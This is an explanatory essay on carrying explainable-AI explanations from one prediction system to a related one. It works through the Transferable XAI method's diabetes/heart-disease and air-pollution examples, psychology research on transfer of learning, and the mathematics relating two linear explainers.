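# Carrying an understanding of one AI system over to a related one: when explanations transfer, when they mislead, and how this is tested

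## What it means to carry an explanation from one AI system to another

A person who has learned how one AI system predicts a patient's risk of diabetes may then have to work with another that predicts the risk of heart disease. Both systems use much the same facts about the patient, so some of what the person has learned should still apply, but some won't, and the person may have no way of telling which parts do.

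The field of explainable AI (XAI) develops ways to show people how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Most of its methods explain one system in isolation. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) observe that people now use several systems, and ask how someone who understands an AI in one application can apply that understanding to a related one. They pair diabetes with heart disease and print the numbers behind the example, so readers can check what carries over.

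### One prediction, explained

The AI in this example is a prediction program, much simpler than a chatbot, that takes in facts about a patient and produces a risk score. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network (a program that adjusts many internal settings until its outputs match past records) on data from 3,310 people in a US national health survey. The network uses six inputs, called *attributes*: age, high blood pressure, chest pain, body mass index or BMI (weight relative to height), average blood sugar, and whether a relative has diabetes.

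One network produces both scores, but a user encounters them as two applications. A *domain* is one AI application, defined by the cases it covers, the decision it predicts and the attributes it uses. The *original domain* is the one a person learns first, and the *target domain* is the related one to which the person then applies that understanding.

Nobody can read a neural network's settings directly, so researchers often fit a much simpler model, the *explainer*, to imitate the network and show users that instead. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) fits a linear model to the AI's predictions rather than to the true answers, because the aim is to describe the AI. The resulting *linear factor explanation* multiplies each attribute's value by a single number, its *factor*, and adds up the results. In the paper's house-price example, the factor for bathrooms is $17,000, so three bathrooms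 contribute $51,000 to the estimated price.

An explanation is global when the same factors apply to every house. Many XAI tools instead give local explanations, which describe the AI's behaviour around a single case. Bo and colleagues point out that these may fail for a dissimilar case even within the same system. A person can carry an explanation to another system only if its factors stay the same across at least some range of cases.

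In Wang and colleagues, the explanation of one 50-year-old patient's diabetes score starts from a *baseline* of 54, the score of a patient who is average in every respect. Being twelve years younger than average takes off 3.2 points, having no high blood pressure takes off 2.8, a BMI slightly below average takes off 1.2, and having no diabetic relative takes off 6.2. Blood sugar has the largest effect, lowering the score by 21 because the patient's level is 4.9 percent and the average is 6.4. The absence of chest pain adds 1.8, because chest pain lowers the score in this explainer. The total is 21, and the AI's own score for the patient is 23.

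### How a second system can differ

Sometimes only the cases change. Bo and colleagues found that the bathroom factor of $17,000 described the smaller houses in their data, while in larger ones each bathroom was worth $51,000 more. The AI still predicts prices from the same attributes, but someone who learned on small houses will badly underestimate how much a bathroom adds to the price of a large one.

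The decision can change while the patients and attributes stay the same, as with the two diseases. The table gives the factors from an explainer that Wang and colleagues fitted to diabetes and heart disease together, with the same 50-year-old as the case. (A "no" counts as zero, and the average of 0.6 for high blood pressure means that six patients in ten have it.)

| Attribute | This patient | Average | Factor for diabetes | Change | Factor for heart disease |
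|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | 50 | 62 | 0.5 | 1.6 times bigger | 0.8 |
| High blood pressure | No | 0.6 | 5.8 | None | 5.8 |
| Chest pain | No | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.8 times bigger | 15 |
| BMI | 28 | 30 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| Average blood sugar (%) | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15 | 5.1 times smaller, reversed | −3 |
| Relative has diabetes | No | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.1 times smaller | 7 |
| Baseline | | | 54 | 1.7 times smaller | 32 |

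For heart disease, this explainer gives the patient a score of 14, and the AI gives 11. BMI matters exactly as much as it did for diabetes, and age matters more. Low blood sugar, which greatly lowered the diabetes score, slightly raises the heart disease score.

Two systems can also predict the same thing for the same people from different attributes. A doctor may think in terms of BMI, while a patient would rather hear about height and weight. In another pair of systems from Wang and colleagues, one explainer adds 0.5 to the risk score for each point of BMI. The other uses weight and height instead, adding 0.2 for each kilogram and subtracting 0.2 for each centimetre. A user who knows what BMI is could have guessed that the score would rise with weight and fall with height. The second system also drops high blood pressure, so height and weight have to account for some of its effect as well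 as that of BMI.

Wang and colleagues cover all these situations with one family of formulas, which uses addition for new cases, multiplication for a new decision and a conversion table for new attributes. They don't claim that the formulas work for every pair. Knowing about house prices doesn't help with a diagnosis, and there is little to learn when two decisions almost always agree.

### What the user can do about it

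The simplest approach is to apply the diabetes factors to heart disease unchanged. This is *overgeneralization*, the use of what one learned in the original domain at a point where the target domain differs. A single case can hide the error. For the patient in the table, the diabetes factors give about 15 and the heart disease explainer gives 14, but the scores are close only by coincidence. The diabetes baseline is 22 points too high for heart disease, and the patient's low blood sugar lowers the diabetes score by about as much. For a patient who is average in everything except a blood sugar of 8.4 percent, two points above the mean, the diabetes factors give 84 and the heart disease factors give 26.

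How much an old understanding helps depends a great deal on the pair, and with some pairs the same habit causes only a small error. Wang and colleagues also built systems that predict two measures of air pollution in Beijing: PM2.5, the concentration of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, and PM10, the concentration of those up to 10. Carbon monoxide, ozone and wind speed have the same factors for both, and the remaining factors and the baseline differ by a multiple of about 1.1. For one hour's readings, the explainer gives 364 micrograms per cubic metre for PM2.5 and 395 for PM10, so a person who repeated the PM2.5 answer for PM10 would be 8 percent too low.

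Learning the second system separately avoids the mistake. It also means memorizing fourteen numbers for the two diseases, some of them twice over.

Alternatively, the user can learn only what changed. *Transferable XAI*, the method of Wang and colleagues, explains a target domain by stating how each original factor changes, as in the "Change" column above. They fit the explainer to favor unchanged factors, to keep the list of changes short. In the disease example, though, only two of the seven lines stay the same. The user has to remember five changes, including one reversal of sign, and do an extra multiplication for each. The method suits PM2.5 and PM10 better, with three of six lines unchanged, but overgeneralizing did little harm there to begin with. The gain should be largest for pairs in which most factors stay the same and one or two change drastically.

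### Two things people call overreliance

Wang and colleagues say that their method mitigates "overreliance on prior explanations", meaning that people lean on what an earlier system taught them. Most research on AI advice uses "overreliance" differently. *Show me the evidence* (2026) uses it to mean accepting an AI's output when that output is wrong, or handing over a decision that the AI ought not to make, as when a doctor accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds the opposite failing, under-reliance, in which people reject correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling, and that it is mostly unintentional.

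Overreliance and overgeneralization can occur separately. Suppose the patient who scored 11 does have heart disease. A user who predicted the 11 exactly, and sends the patient home because of it, has understood the AI very well but overrelied on it. A user who expects 84 where the explainer gives 26 has overgeneralized, but has not accepted any output from the AI. It seems clearer to keep *overreliance* for following an AI when it is wrong, and to call the other error overgeneralization.

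Overgeneralization may still be linked to overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces overreliance to a mismatch between a system and what its user trusts or expects it to do. An expectation carried over from an older system could create such a mismatch, but evidence of overgeneralization alone doesn't show that it leads to overreliance.

### Understanding of what?

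Understanding an explainer, understanding the AI it explains and understanding the world are different achievements. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies in which people received explanations from a model. They found that every measure of understanding concerned the true answer, the model's prediction, or the model's errors, which are the cases where its prediction differs from the true answer. People who learn from an explainer may also come to understand the explainer itself, which can differ from the AI.

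*Explainer fidelity* is how closely the explainer's output matches the AI's. In Wang and colleagues, the explainers captured 72 percent of the variation in the network's diabetes scores and 74 percent for heart disease, so someone who fully understands the explainer will still misjudge the network's output fairly often. The network itself classified 83 percent of people correctly for diabetes and 74.3 percent for heart disease. A linear model that the researchers trained directly on the health records classified 73.9 percent correctly for heart disease, and the gap was smaller than the variation between test rounds. A neural network may therefore not have been needed for heart disease, and if the linear model had been used instead, the factors would have explained it exactly.

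The factor for chest pain shows that an explainer can differ from the AI it explains. In the first diabetes explanation above, chest pain lowers the score (a factor of −5.4), but in the explainer in the table it raises the score (8.6). This is probably because the researchers fitted the second explainer to both diseases at once, using a method that favors similar factors for each. Whatever the reason, a user who concludes that "the AI thinks chest pain makes diabetes less likely" has learned about one explainer, not necessarily about the AI.

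The blood sugar factor raises the same worry about applying the explanation to the world. High blood sugar is a well-known risk factor for heart disease, yet in the table it lowers the score. A doctor might reasonably warn against reading this as a medical finding, drawing on knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues argue formally that an explanation derived from a model can improve a person's understanding of that model, but cannot improve their understanding of the true answers or the model's errors unless the person is assumed to have some relevant intuition about the task.

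It matters which of these a study tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a case and predicts what the AI or its explainer will output. *Decision faithfulness*, the main measure in Wang and colleagues, is how closely the participant's estimate matches the explainer's output. A participant can score well on this measure and still be wrong about both the AI and the patient.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

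Psychologists have studied for about a century how far knowledge from one task helps with another. Their research can suggest which pairs of systems should be easy to move between and which are likely to mislead, though nearly all of it concerns schoolwork and skills rather than AI explanations. Formal analysis can establish how two explainers relate, and so how much a learner with a perfect memory would have to revise their understanding. It doesn't show whether real people can manage that revision.

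To see how people carry an explanation from one system to another, researchers have to watch them do it. In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work, which is a good way to catch mistakes such as multiplying a heart patient's values by diabetes factors. Wang and colleagues did this with 16 university students for the disease and pollution pairs, which is enough to identify strategies but hardly enough to tell how common each one is. Controlled experiments assign people at random to different explanations, so that differences in their estimates can be attributed to the explanations. The corresponding experiment had 400 online participants, who typically spent 71 minutes on it and earned a bonus for accuracy. People in an ordinary job have more time to learn and usually less reason to do the arithmetic.

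Other experiments remove the AI that people learned from, or replace it with an updated model, and observe what people continue to do. These are closer to how the problem arises at work, but they often measure the quality of the final decision, which depends on knowledge of the task as well as understanding of the AI. An experiment on overreliance must include cases where the correct answer is known and the AI gets it wrong, and participants must be free to reject the AI's output.

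## What the psychology of learning predicts

Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on a later task *transfer of learning*. Transfer is positive when the earlier learning helps, and negative when people do worse than they would have without it. A user who moves from the diabetes system to the heart disease system may experience both with a single patient, because the old BMI factor still applies but the old blood sugar factor is badly wrong.

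### Which factors should carry over

Early in the twentieth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. For AI systems, this suggests counting the factors that stay the same. Understanding should then transfer more easily in the pollution pair than in the disease pair, because the pollution pair shares more of its factors.

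That count is probably too strict. A user who keeps the diabetes factor for chest pain will be 6.4 points too low for a heart patient who has it, but a user who assumes that chest pain has no effect will be 15 points too low. The old factor is wrong and still useful. With blood sugar it's the other way round: keeping the diabetes factor costs 18 points for every percentage point above or below the average, and ignoring blood sugar altogether costs only 3. In general, an old factor is better than none if it has the same sign as the new one and is less than twice as large. Five of the six disease factors pass this test, so most of the danger in this pair comes from one attribute. (The test is a little generous to the old factors, as few people would really assume that chest pain has nothing to do with heart disease.)

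It's also unclear what should count as an element. Blood sugar has the same name and units in both systems, so it looks like a shared element on the screen, although its effect has reversed. If people rely on the name, they will carry the old factor over with some confidence. Negative transfer therefore seems most likely when an attribute's effect changes but its name doesn't.

The education researchers David Perkins and Gavriel Salomon distinguish *near transfer*, between situations that closely resemble each other, from *far transfer*, between situations that seem remote. Two AI systems that score the same patient for different diseases are about as near as two systems can get. But the distinction depends on how similar situations seem, which can differ from how much they have in common. For example, a system that uses height and weight seems less similar to one that uses BMI than it is.

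### When people don't see the connection

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied far transfer with a medical puzzle. A doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumor, but at full strength they also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and at low strength they harm neither. The best solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that only a large force would set off, so he divides his army into small groups and sends them along different roads to arrive at the same time.

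In one experiment, 27 students memorized this story and two unrelated ones for what they thought was a memory test. The researchers then gave everyone the tumor puzzle and told some of them that one of the stories might contain a hint. Eleven of the 12 students who were told this found the solution (92 percent), compared with 3 of the 15 who weren't (20 percent). The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well. Twelve of the 15 students who weren't told about the hint said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories.

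These groups are small, but the effect is very large and has been replicated. When students had only the general's story to remember, 43 percent found the solution before a hint, and 76 percent had found it by the end. Pedone et al. (2001) summarize Gick and Holyoak's results as about 10 percent success with no story, 30 percent with a story, and roughly another 50 percent after a hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students did significantly better with a hint.

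Most of the students could apply the story once they thought of it. A user who knows the BMI factor and then meets a system that lists height and weight may be in a similar position, so we should expect many such users to make little use of what they know until someone explains the connection. This prediction doesn't apply to every pair of systems. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics and computer programming often use one example problem as a guide to the next, and that spontaneous transfer becomes much rarer when the problems come from different fields and look different. Two disease scores with the same six attributes look so similar that almost everyone will notice the resemblance, and the greater risk is that they will trust it too much.

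Gick and Holyoak provide less evidence on that risk. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. The matching solution is to operate on the patient, which the puzzle rules out, yet 8 of the 10 students who read this version suggested an operation, against 43 percent of the students in the other groups. The difference suggests negative transfer, but only weakly. Five of the 10 students who had read no story also suggested an operation. The researchers counted every idea a student mentioned, including ones the student later rejected, and four of the eight suggested operating only after the experimenter had prompted them to use the story.

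There is better evidence that a good analogy stops people from looking for other solutions. In an experiment with 143 students, 28 percent of those who had read no story proposed shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 percent of those who had read about the attack on the fortress. Similarly, someone who expects heart disease to work like diabetes might never ask whether a different attribute now matters most.

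The same experiment included a story that matched the problem less closely, in which the general divides his army to put on an impressive parade. Of the students given this story, 49 percent found the solution, compared with 76 percent of those given the attack story and 8 percent of those given no story. Transfer seems to decline gradually as two problems become less alike, which is encouraging for users whose second system only partly resembles the first.

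A vague hint was safe in these studies because the story contained one useful idea and nothing that would do much harm. An equally vague hint about AI systems, such as "this model works much like the diabetes model", would encourage users to reuse all six factors, including the one for blood sugar. A safe hint has to name the factors that changed, as Transferable XAI does.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people extract the general principle from a story. Asking students to summarize a single story, stating the principle for them or adding a diagram helped little. Comparing two stories with the same solution worked better. If people learn from AI explanations in the same way, someone who has used only a system that predicts diabetes risk will find it hard to tell which of its factors are typical of disease risk and which are specific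 to diabetes, however well they know the numbers. Comparing explanations from two systems may teach them more, and the benefit might appear mainly when they use a third.

The percentages for the puzzle are hard to apply to AI explanations because the puzzle's solution is a single idea, which a student either has or doesn't have. To predict a heart disease score, a user has to remember a baseline and six factors and then do the arithmetic. A user who sees exactly how the two systems are related can still get the total wrong. The studies of analogy give a reasonable idea of when users will try to reuse what they know, but almost no idea of how accurate their estimates will be.

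### Why explaining favors broad rules

According to one family of philosophical theories, a good explanation shows that what it explains is part of a broad pattern. Williams and Lombrozo argue in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* that explaining helps people learn because it makes them look for such patterns in what they have seen. If so, explaining should hinder learning when the pattern has exceptions. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this prediction in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013).

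In their first experiment, 240 participants learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own color, one feature that suited it to a cold or a warm climate (such as heavy insulation) and three irrelevant features. Participants guessed the type, saw the correct answer and then studied the vehicle for seven seconds. During that time, half of them had an on-screen instruction to explain aloud why the vehicle might be of that type, while the other half said whatever they were thinking. Each participant continued until they classified all ten correctly or had completed 15 rounds.

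Climate predicted a vehicle's type every time for some participants but failed for two vehicles in ten for a second group, who had to remember the colors to get everything right. In that group, 52 percent of those who explained never reached a perfect round, compared with 25 percent of those who thought aloud. When the pattern was reliable, explainers learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Explainers also remembered less about the colors in both cases, which suggests that they focused on the pattern at the expense of the individual vehicles.

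The second experiment replaced the vehicles with ten fictional people who gave to charity either rarely or frequently. Its 164 participants could tell the two kinds apart by age and personality, or by remembering each person's name and face. This time the comparison group expected to explain the behavior later, so both groups had reason to think that an explanation existed. Explaining made no clear difference when the patterns held for everyone. When each pattern had two exceptions, explainers made more errors. Even in the fifth and last round, after repeated corrections, they got the exceptions wrong more often than the comparison group.

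The two diseases have the structure that caused the trouble. In the explainer for diabetes, every factor is positive, so a user who wonders why the AI gives some patients high scores could conclude that more of any listed factor means more risk. For heart disease, that rule holds for five attributes but fails for blood sugar. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) present evidence that people who explain use what they already know to judge how far a pattern extends. That may not help here, because a user's medical knowledge and experience with the diabetes system would both suggest the wrong sign for blood sugar.

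These experiments are hard to apply to explainable AI because the participants made up their own explanations, while the user of an explainer receives one ready-made. Williams and colleagues expect that a prompt to explain may do nothing when good instruction already lets learners find the broad pattern, and a list of factors is roughly that kind of instruction. The exceptions were also harder to learn than a changed factor. In the vehicle experiment, they moved to different vehicles in every round, so no refinement of the climate rule could have captured them, whereas the factor for blood sugar is the same for every heart patient and the user can read it. The hazard seems most relevant to people who work out what the AI is doing from a series of cases. I expect it to be much smaller for someone who has the factors of both systems on the screen.

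### Reading too much into an AI explanation

People also go beyond the explanations they are given. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to interpret explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. The two kinds of model they used were simple enough to explain exactly, so any misunderstanding came from the reader and not from a mismatch between the explanation and the model.

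Every participant saw four types of explanation. A feature importance chart ranked the attributes by how much they mattered to the model overall. A decision surface mapped how one person's result would change as two of the attributes varied. A counterfactual gave a small change that would have turned a high-risk result into a low-risk one. The last type was the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree of yes-or-no questions. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement (the researchers call this *explicated* information) but not the other (*unspecified* information). For example, the importance chart doesn't show the direction of any effect, so participants couldn't tell from it whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

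Participants correctly judged the statement that an explanation made explicit 85 percent of the time for the decision surface, 68 percent for feature importance, 53 percent for the counterfactual and 50 percent for the model itself. They did far worse at recognizing what an explanation left open. Even with the counterfactual, where they did best, only 39 percent correctly chose "cannot infer", compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. Those who inferred a claim that the explanation didn't make were also more confident than those who noticed that it was missing.

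Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easier to misread, but their results only partly support this. People misread the counterfactual less often than the two easier explanations, which fits the conclusion. But participants were not significantly better at recognizing the limits of the model itself than those of the two easy explanations, even though the model was the hardest of the four to understand. Some of the errors may also not be misreadings. A person who answers "true" when asked whether a higher BMI raises the predicted risk could be relying on general medical knowledge, although they were asked to go by the explanation.

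The overconfidence resembles the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to feel that they understand something much more deeply than they do. Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read explanations of single predictions. Xuan and colleagues report that these readers drew conclusions about how the AI behaves in general. Someone who generalizes from one patient to all patients without noticing has little reason not to generalize from diabetes to heart disease, even though that is a larger step. According to Wang and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues found that what people learn from explanations in one decision task can carry over to another.

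Xuan and colleagues could have observed such a spillover, but they tried to prevent it. They presented each participant's four explanations as coming from four separate models, for diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease and bowel disease, so that participants wouldn't combine information across them. To check that this worked, they confirmed that scores didn't improve during the survey. That rules out a general benefit from practice, but it would not reveal overgeneralization. If a participant learned from one disease's chart that glucose matters most and assumed the same of the next disease, they would have lost a point for reading too much into the second explanation, even though their mistake was carrying over what they learned from the first.

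## How the explanations of two systems can be related mathematically

The harm done by reusing an old explanation depends on how much the two explainers differ. When both are linear, anyone who has their factors can calculate the difference exactly for any case. The same calculation shows what a user would have to learn to understand the second system correctly.

### Measuring from the average

A linear explainer that uses raw attribute values also needs a constant, which is its output when every attribute is zero. This constant is hard to interpret. In the house-price explainer of Bo and colleagues, it is −$917,000, the price of a brand-new house with no bathrooms, no floor area and a quality grade of zero. The diabetes explainer in the earlier table would have a constant of about −98, for a newborn with no weight and no blood sugar.

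Wang and colleagues get rid of the constant by measuring every attribute from its average. Call the list of factors w, the attribute values x, their averages x̄ and the constant c. The output for a case is w · x + c, where the dot means "multiply each pair and add up". The output for the average case is w · x̄ + c, which is the baseline. Subtracting the second expression from the first removes c and leaves

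output = w · (x − x̄) + baseline

The factors don't change, because a year of age adds the same amount whether counting starts at birth or at 62. The baseline is now the output for a case that could exist.

This also makes two explainers easier to compare. Bo and colleagues measure from zero. The main changes in their explainer for large houses are that each thousand square feet is worth $120,000 more and the constant is $371,000 lower. For a new house, these changes cancel at about 3,100 square feet. Much of the drop in the constant therefore only offsets the higher price of floor area, and would probably disappear if they measured from the average large house.

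### One formula for three kinds of change

Let w_O be the factors of the original domain and w_T those of the target domain. Wang and colleagues relate them by

w_T = A w_O + b

Here A is a matrix (a grid of numbers) and b is a list of numbers. Each new factor is a weighted sum of the old factors plus a fixed number. This kind of mapping is an *affine transformation*.

With six attributes, A has 36 entries and b has six, far more than the six new factors they are meant to explain. The formula can connect any two linear explainers with the same attributes, however unrelated the systems are, because A can leave every old factor unchanged and b can be the difference between the new and old factors. A fit is therefore not evidence that the systems are similar. A more useful test is whether the formula still fits when A and b contain very few changes. Wang and colleagues restrict A and b differently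 for each kind of domain.

When only the cases change, they use addition. A leaves each factor as it is, and b lists the amounts to add:

w_T = w_O + b

Bo and colleagues use this method, and their results for houses show what the restriction does. When they fit separate explainers to small and large houses, a bathroom is worth $16,000 in a small house and $57,000 in a large one, and a thousand square feet of floor area is worth $63,000 in a small house and $240,000 in a large one. (The bathroom figures quoted earlier, $17,000 and $51,000, come from the paper's introductory example, not from these explainers.) When they fit the two explainers together and penalize changes between them, a bathroom is worth $25,000 in every house, while a thousand square feet is worth $95,000 in a small house and $215,000 in a large one. The user has one less change to learn, but no longer learns that bathrooms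 may matter more in large houses.

The list of changes also depends on the boundary between small and large. Bo and colleagues chose 2,500 square feet because it gave the best fit. When they tried boundaries below 1,800 square feet, the change in the floor-area factor shrank to zero.

When the decision changes, as from diabetes to heart disease, Wang and colleagues use multiplication instead. Each factor gets its own scale, k, and b is zero:

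new factor = k × old factor

A scale of 1 means no change, a scale above 1 means a stronger effect, and a negative scale means the effect has reversed. For blood sugar, k is about −0.2, listed in the table as "5.1 times smaller, reversed".

Scales are useful because they don't depend on units. If age were measured in decades, the additive change in its factor would be 3 points instead of 0.3, but the factor would still be 1.6 times bigger. The main weakness of scales is that they can't change a factor of zero. If chest pain had no effect on the diabetes score, no scale could produce the 15 points it adds for heart disease. The general formula could handle this by also adding an amount, but the version for decisions has no additive part.

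### Converting one set of attributes into another

When the attributes change, the new ones have no old factors to add to or multiply. A user who knows the factor for BMI but needs factors for weight and height has to derive them from how those attributes relate to BMI.

Suppose a matrix M converts the target attributes into the original ones, all measured from their averages:

original values = M × target values

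Both explainers predict the same thing for the same cases, so Wang and colleagues set their outputs equal. The baselines are also equal and cancel, which leaves

w_T · (target values) = w_O · (M × target values)

For this to hold in every case, w_T must equal Mᵀ w_O, where Mᵀ is the *transpose* of M, which is M with its rows and columns swapped. Each row of M shows how to compute one original attribute, such as BMI, from the new ones. Each column shows how much one new attribute, such as weight, contributes to each original attribute. The factor for weight is therefore the sum of the entries in its column, each multiplied by the factor for the matching original attribute.

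BMI is a good test because we know its formula, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. For someone 170 centimetres tall with a BMI of 30, another kilogram raises BMI by about 0.35, and another centimetre lowers it by about 0.35. If the factor for BMI is 0.5, the factors for weight and height should be about 0.17 and −0.18. These round to the 0.2 and −0.2 in the explainer, although rounding could hide some effect of high blood pressure, which the second system also lacks.

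The conversion is accurate only near the average, because BMI isn't a weighted sum of weight and height. For someone who is 150 centimetres tall and weighs 120 kilograms, it gives a BMI of about 49 instead of 53. At half a point of risk per point of BMI, this error changes the risk by about two points, which hardly matters.

Wang and colleagues also built two systems that predict PM2.5 from four shared attributes plus either air pressure or temperature. The pressure factor is −1.8 and the conversion from temperature to pressure is −0.7, so the temperature factor is −1.8 × −0.7, or about 1.3. Warmer hours tend to have lower pressure, and lower pressure is associated with more pollution, so the predicted pollution rises with temperature.

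The link between temperature and pressure is a correlation in the Beijing records, not an exact conversion like Celsius to Fahrenheit. The paper attributes it to the ideal gas law, but at a fixed density that law makes pressure rise with temperature, not fall. The likelier reason is that Beijing's winters are cold and have high air pressure. The conversion could therefore be wrong in a city with a different climate, even if the formulas are right. More generally, the transposed matrix gives the correct factors only to the extent that the old attributes can be computed from the new ones. Height and weight alone, for example, don't determine whether a patient has high blood pressure, and whatever M fails to recover is lost from the output.

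### Fitting both explainers at once

Wang and colleagues don't fit two explainers and then look for a relationship. They choose both sets of factors and the changes together, so as to make the following total as small as possible:

error in the original domain + error in the target domain + λ × size of the changes

Each error is the average squared difference between the explainer's output and the AI's. The number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter list of changes. They used 0.1 for the two diseases and 10 for the two pollutants, and 100 and 30 for the corresponding pairs with different attributes. These values aren't comparable because the errors are calculated from risk points for the diseases and micrograms for the pollutants.

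The size of the changes depends on the kind of domain:

| What differs | Form of the relation | What the penalty adds up |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | Add an amount to each factor | The size of each added amount |
| The decision | Multiply each factor by a scale | The distance of each scale from 1 |
| The attributes | Convert with a matrix | For shared attributes, any departure from "each converts to itself"; elsewhere, the size of every entry |

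All three penalties use the absolute sizes of changes rather than their squares, so small changes tend to shrink to exactly zero. Each equal step towards zero reduces an absolute penalty by the same amount, whereas shrinking a change from 0.1 to zero barely reduces a squared penalty, so many small changes remain.

The penalty on scales depends on which domain comes first. Going from diabetes to heart disease, the blood sugar scale is −0.2, which is 1.2 away from 1. Going the other way, it is −5.1, which is 6.1 away. Over all six factors, the penalty comes to about 2.7 in one direction and 7 in the other, for the same two explainers. Fitting the pair with heart disease as the original domain could therefore produce different factors for both diseases. Wang and colleagues display a scale of 0.2 as "5 times smaller" because readers might misjudge scales below 1, but their penalty still treats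 the two directions differently.

Joint fitting also changes the original explainer, and its penalty could have turned the chest pain factor for diabetes positive. If the factor for heart disease is 15, starting from a diabetes factor of −5.4 requires a scale of −2.8 and incurs a penalty of 3.8, while starting from 8.6 incurs a penalty of only about 0.8. Changing what the user learns about diabetes can therefore incur a smaller penalty than reporting a reversal. Bo and colleagues point out a similar shift in their factors for typical houses.

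This is a problem for anyone who learned the first system before the second existed. A hospital that taught its staff the diabetes factors last year can't simply replace those factors when it buys a heart disease system. The formulas allow it to keep the old factors fixed and fit only the changes, but the list of changes would probably be longer or the fit worse.

### Two measures of air pollution

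The pair with PM2.5 and PM10 is the easiest example of the method. The table works through one hour of readings from the tutorial that Wang and colleagues gave participants. Gases are in micrograms per cubic metre and wind is in metres per second.

| Attribute | This hour | Average | Factor for PM2.5 | Adds to PM2.5 | Change for PM10 | Adds to PM10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 19 | 28 | 0.3 | −2.8 | 1.1 times bigger | −3 |
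| Nitrogen dioxide | 118 | 85 | 1 | 32 | 1.1 times bigger | 34 |
| Carbon monoxide | 6,800 | 2,668 | 0.04 | 148 | None | 149 |
| Ozone | 2 | 41 | 0.3 | −12 | None | −13 |
| Wind speed | 1.3 | 1.4 | −1.9 | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| Baseline | | | | 199 | 1.1 times bigger | 228 |
| Explainer's output | | | | 364 | | 395 |

The AI's own outputs for this hour are 377 and 414. The explainer's two outputs differ by 31, of which the baseline accounts for 29 and nitrogen dioxide for 2. The other differences nearly cancel. Even the factors marked "None" differ slightly, which is why carbon monoxide adds 148 in one column and 149 in the other.

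For the two other PM10 hours in the paper, the PM2.5 factors would give answers roughly 30 to 35 micrograms too low. A user who ignored the multipliers and just added 30 to the PM2.5 answer would be within about 5 micrograms in all three hours.

Rounding matters more than most of the listed changes. A user who multiplies the displayed baseline by the displayed scale gets 199 × 1.1 = 219 instead of 228. For carbon monoxide, the displayed factor of 0.04 gives 165 instead of 148, an error of more than half the difference between the two pollutants. Participants could see the exact numbers by pointing at them, but few people would memorize a scale of 1.146.

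### What it costs to reuse the old factors

The error from treating the target domain exactly like the original one follows directly from the two explainers. Subtract the correct output from the output that the old factors give:

error = (old baseline − new baseline) + sum of (old factor − new factor) × (value − average)

Any factor that stays the same drops out. For the two diseases, BMI and high blood pressure disappear from the formula, and a user who applies the diabetes explainer to a heart patient will be too high by

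22 + 18 × (blood sugar − 6.4) − 0.3 × (age − 62) − 6.4 × (chest pain − 0.3) + 0.9 × (diabetic relative − 0.5)

where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. For the 50-year-old in the earlier table, these terms come to 22, −27, 3.6, 1.9 and −0.5, and nearly cancel.

Such a coincidence is more common than it looks. For a patient who is otherwise average, the error is zero at a blood sugar of about 5.2 percent, which is a healthy level. A user whose first few heart patients all have healthy blood sugar could see the diabetes factors work well and come to trust them, then meet a patient for whom they fail badly.

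The formula also shows that a large change in a factor can cause only a small error if the attribute varies little. The factor for chest pain changes by 6.4 and the factor for age by only 0.3. But because chest pain is either present or absent, its change makes a difference of at most 4.5 points for any patient, while the change for age makes a difference of 6 points for an 82-year-old. Users can't tell this from the "times bigger" figures they see, 1.8 and 1.6.

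When the errors are averaged over all the patients in the sample, only the baseline gap remains, because values measured from their average sum to zero. The gap is therefore a constant bias, and the changed factors scatter the errors around it. Users can correct the bias with a single number, as in the pollution example, but to remove the scatter they have to learn which factors changed. The scatter is small for the pollutants and large for the diseases, where almost all of it comes from blood sugar.

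The earlier test for whether an old factor is better than none checks whether the scale k is above one half. A factor that becomes ten times stronger is still worth carrying over, because the user has the direction right and accounts for a tenth of the effect.

Every reversal fails this test, but some fail it much worse than others. Applying the diabetes factor for blood sugar to heart disease causes six times the error of ignoring blood sugar. Applying the small negative factor from heart disease to diabetes causes the same error of 18 points for each percentage point, but ignoring blood sugar would cause an error of 15, so using the old factor is only slightly worse. Reversals mislead most when a strong effect becomes a weak one with the opposite sign.

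The penalty used in fitting doesn't measure any of this. It is 2 for a factor that triples and 1.2 for the reversal of blood sugar, even though only the tripled factor is still helpful. It also doesn't depend on how large the old factor was or how much the attribute varies. A penalty based on the error formula would prioritize the changes that users most need to know about, though the resulting list might be longer.

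### The data and the cost in accuracy

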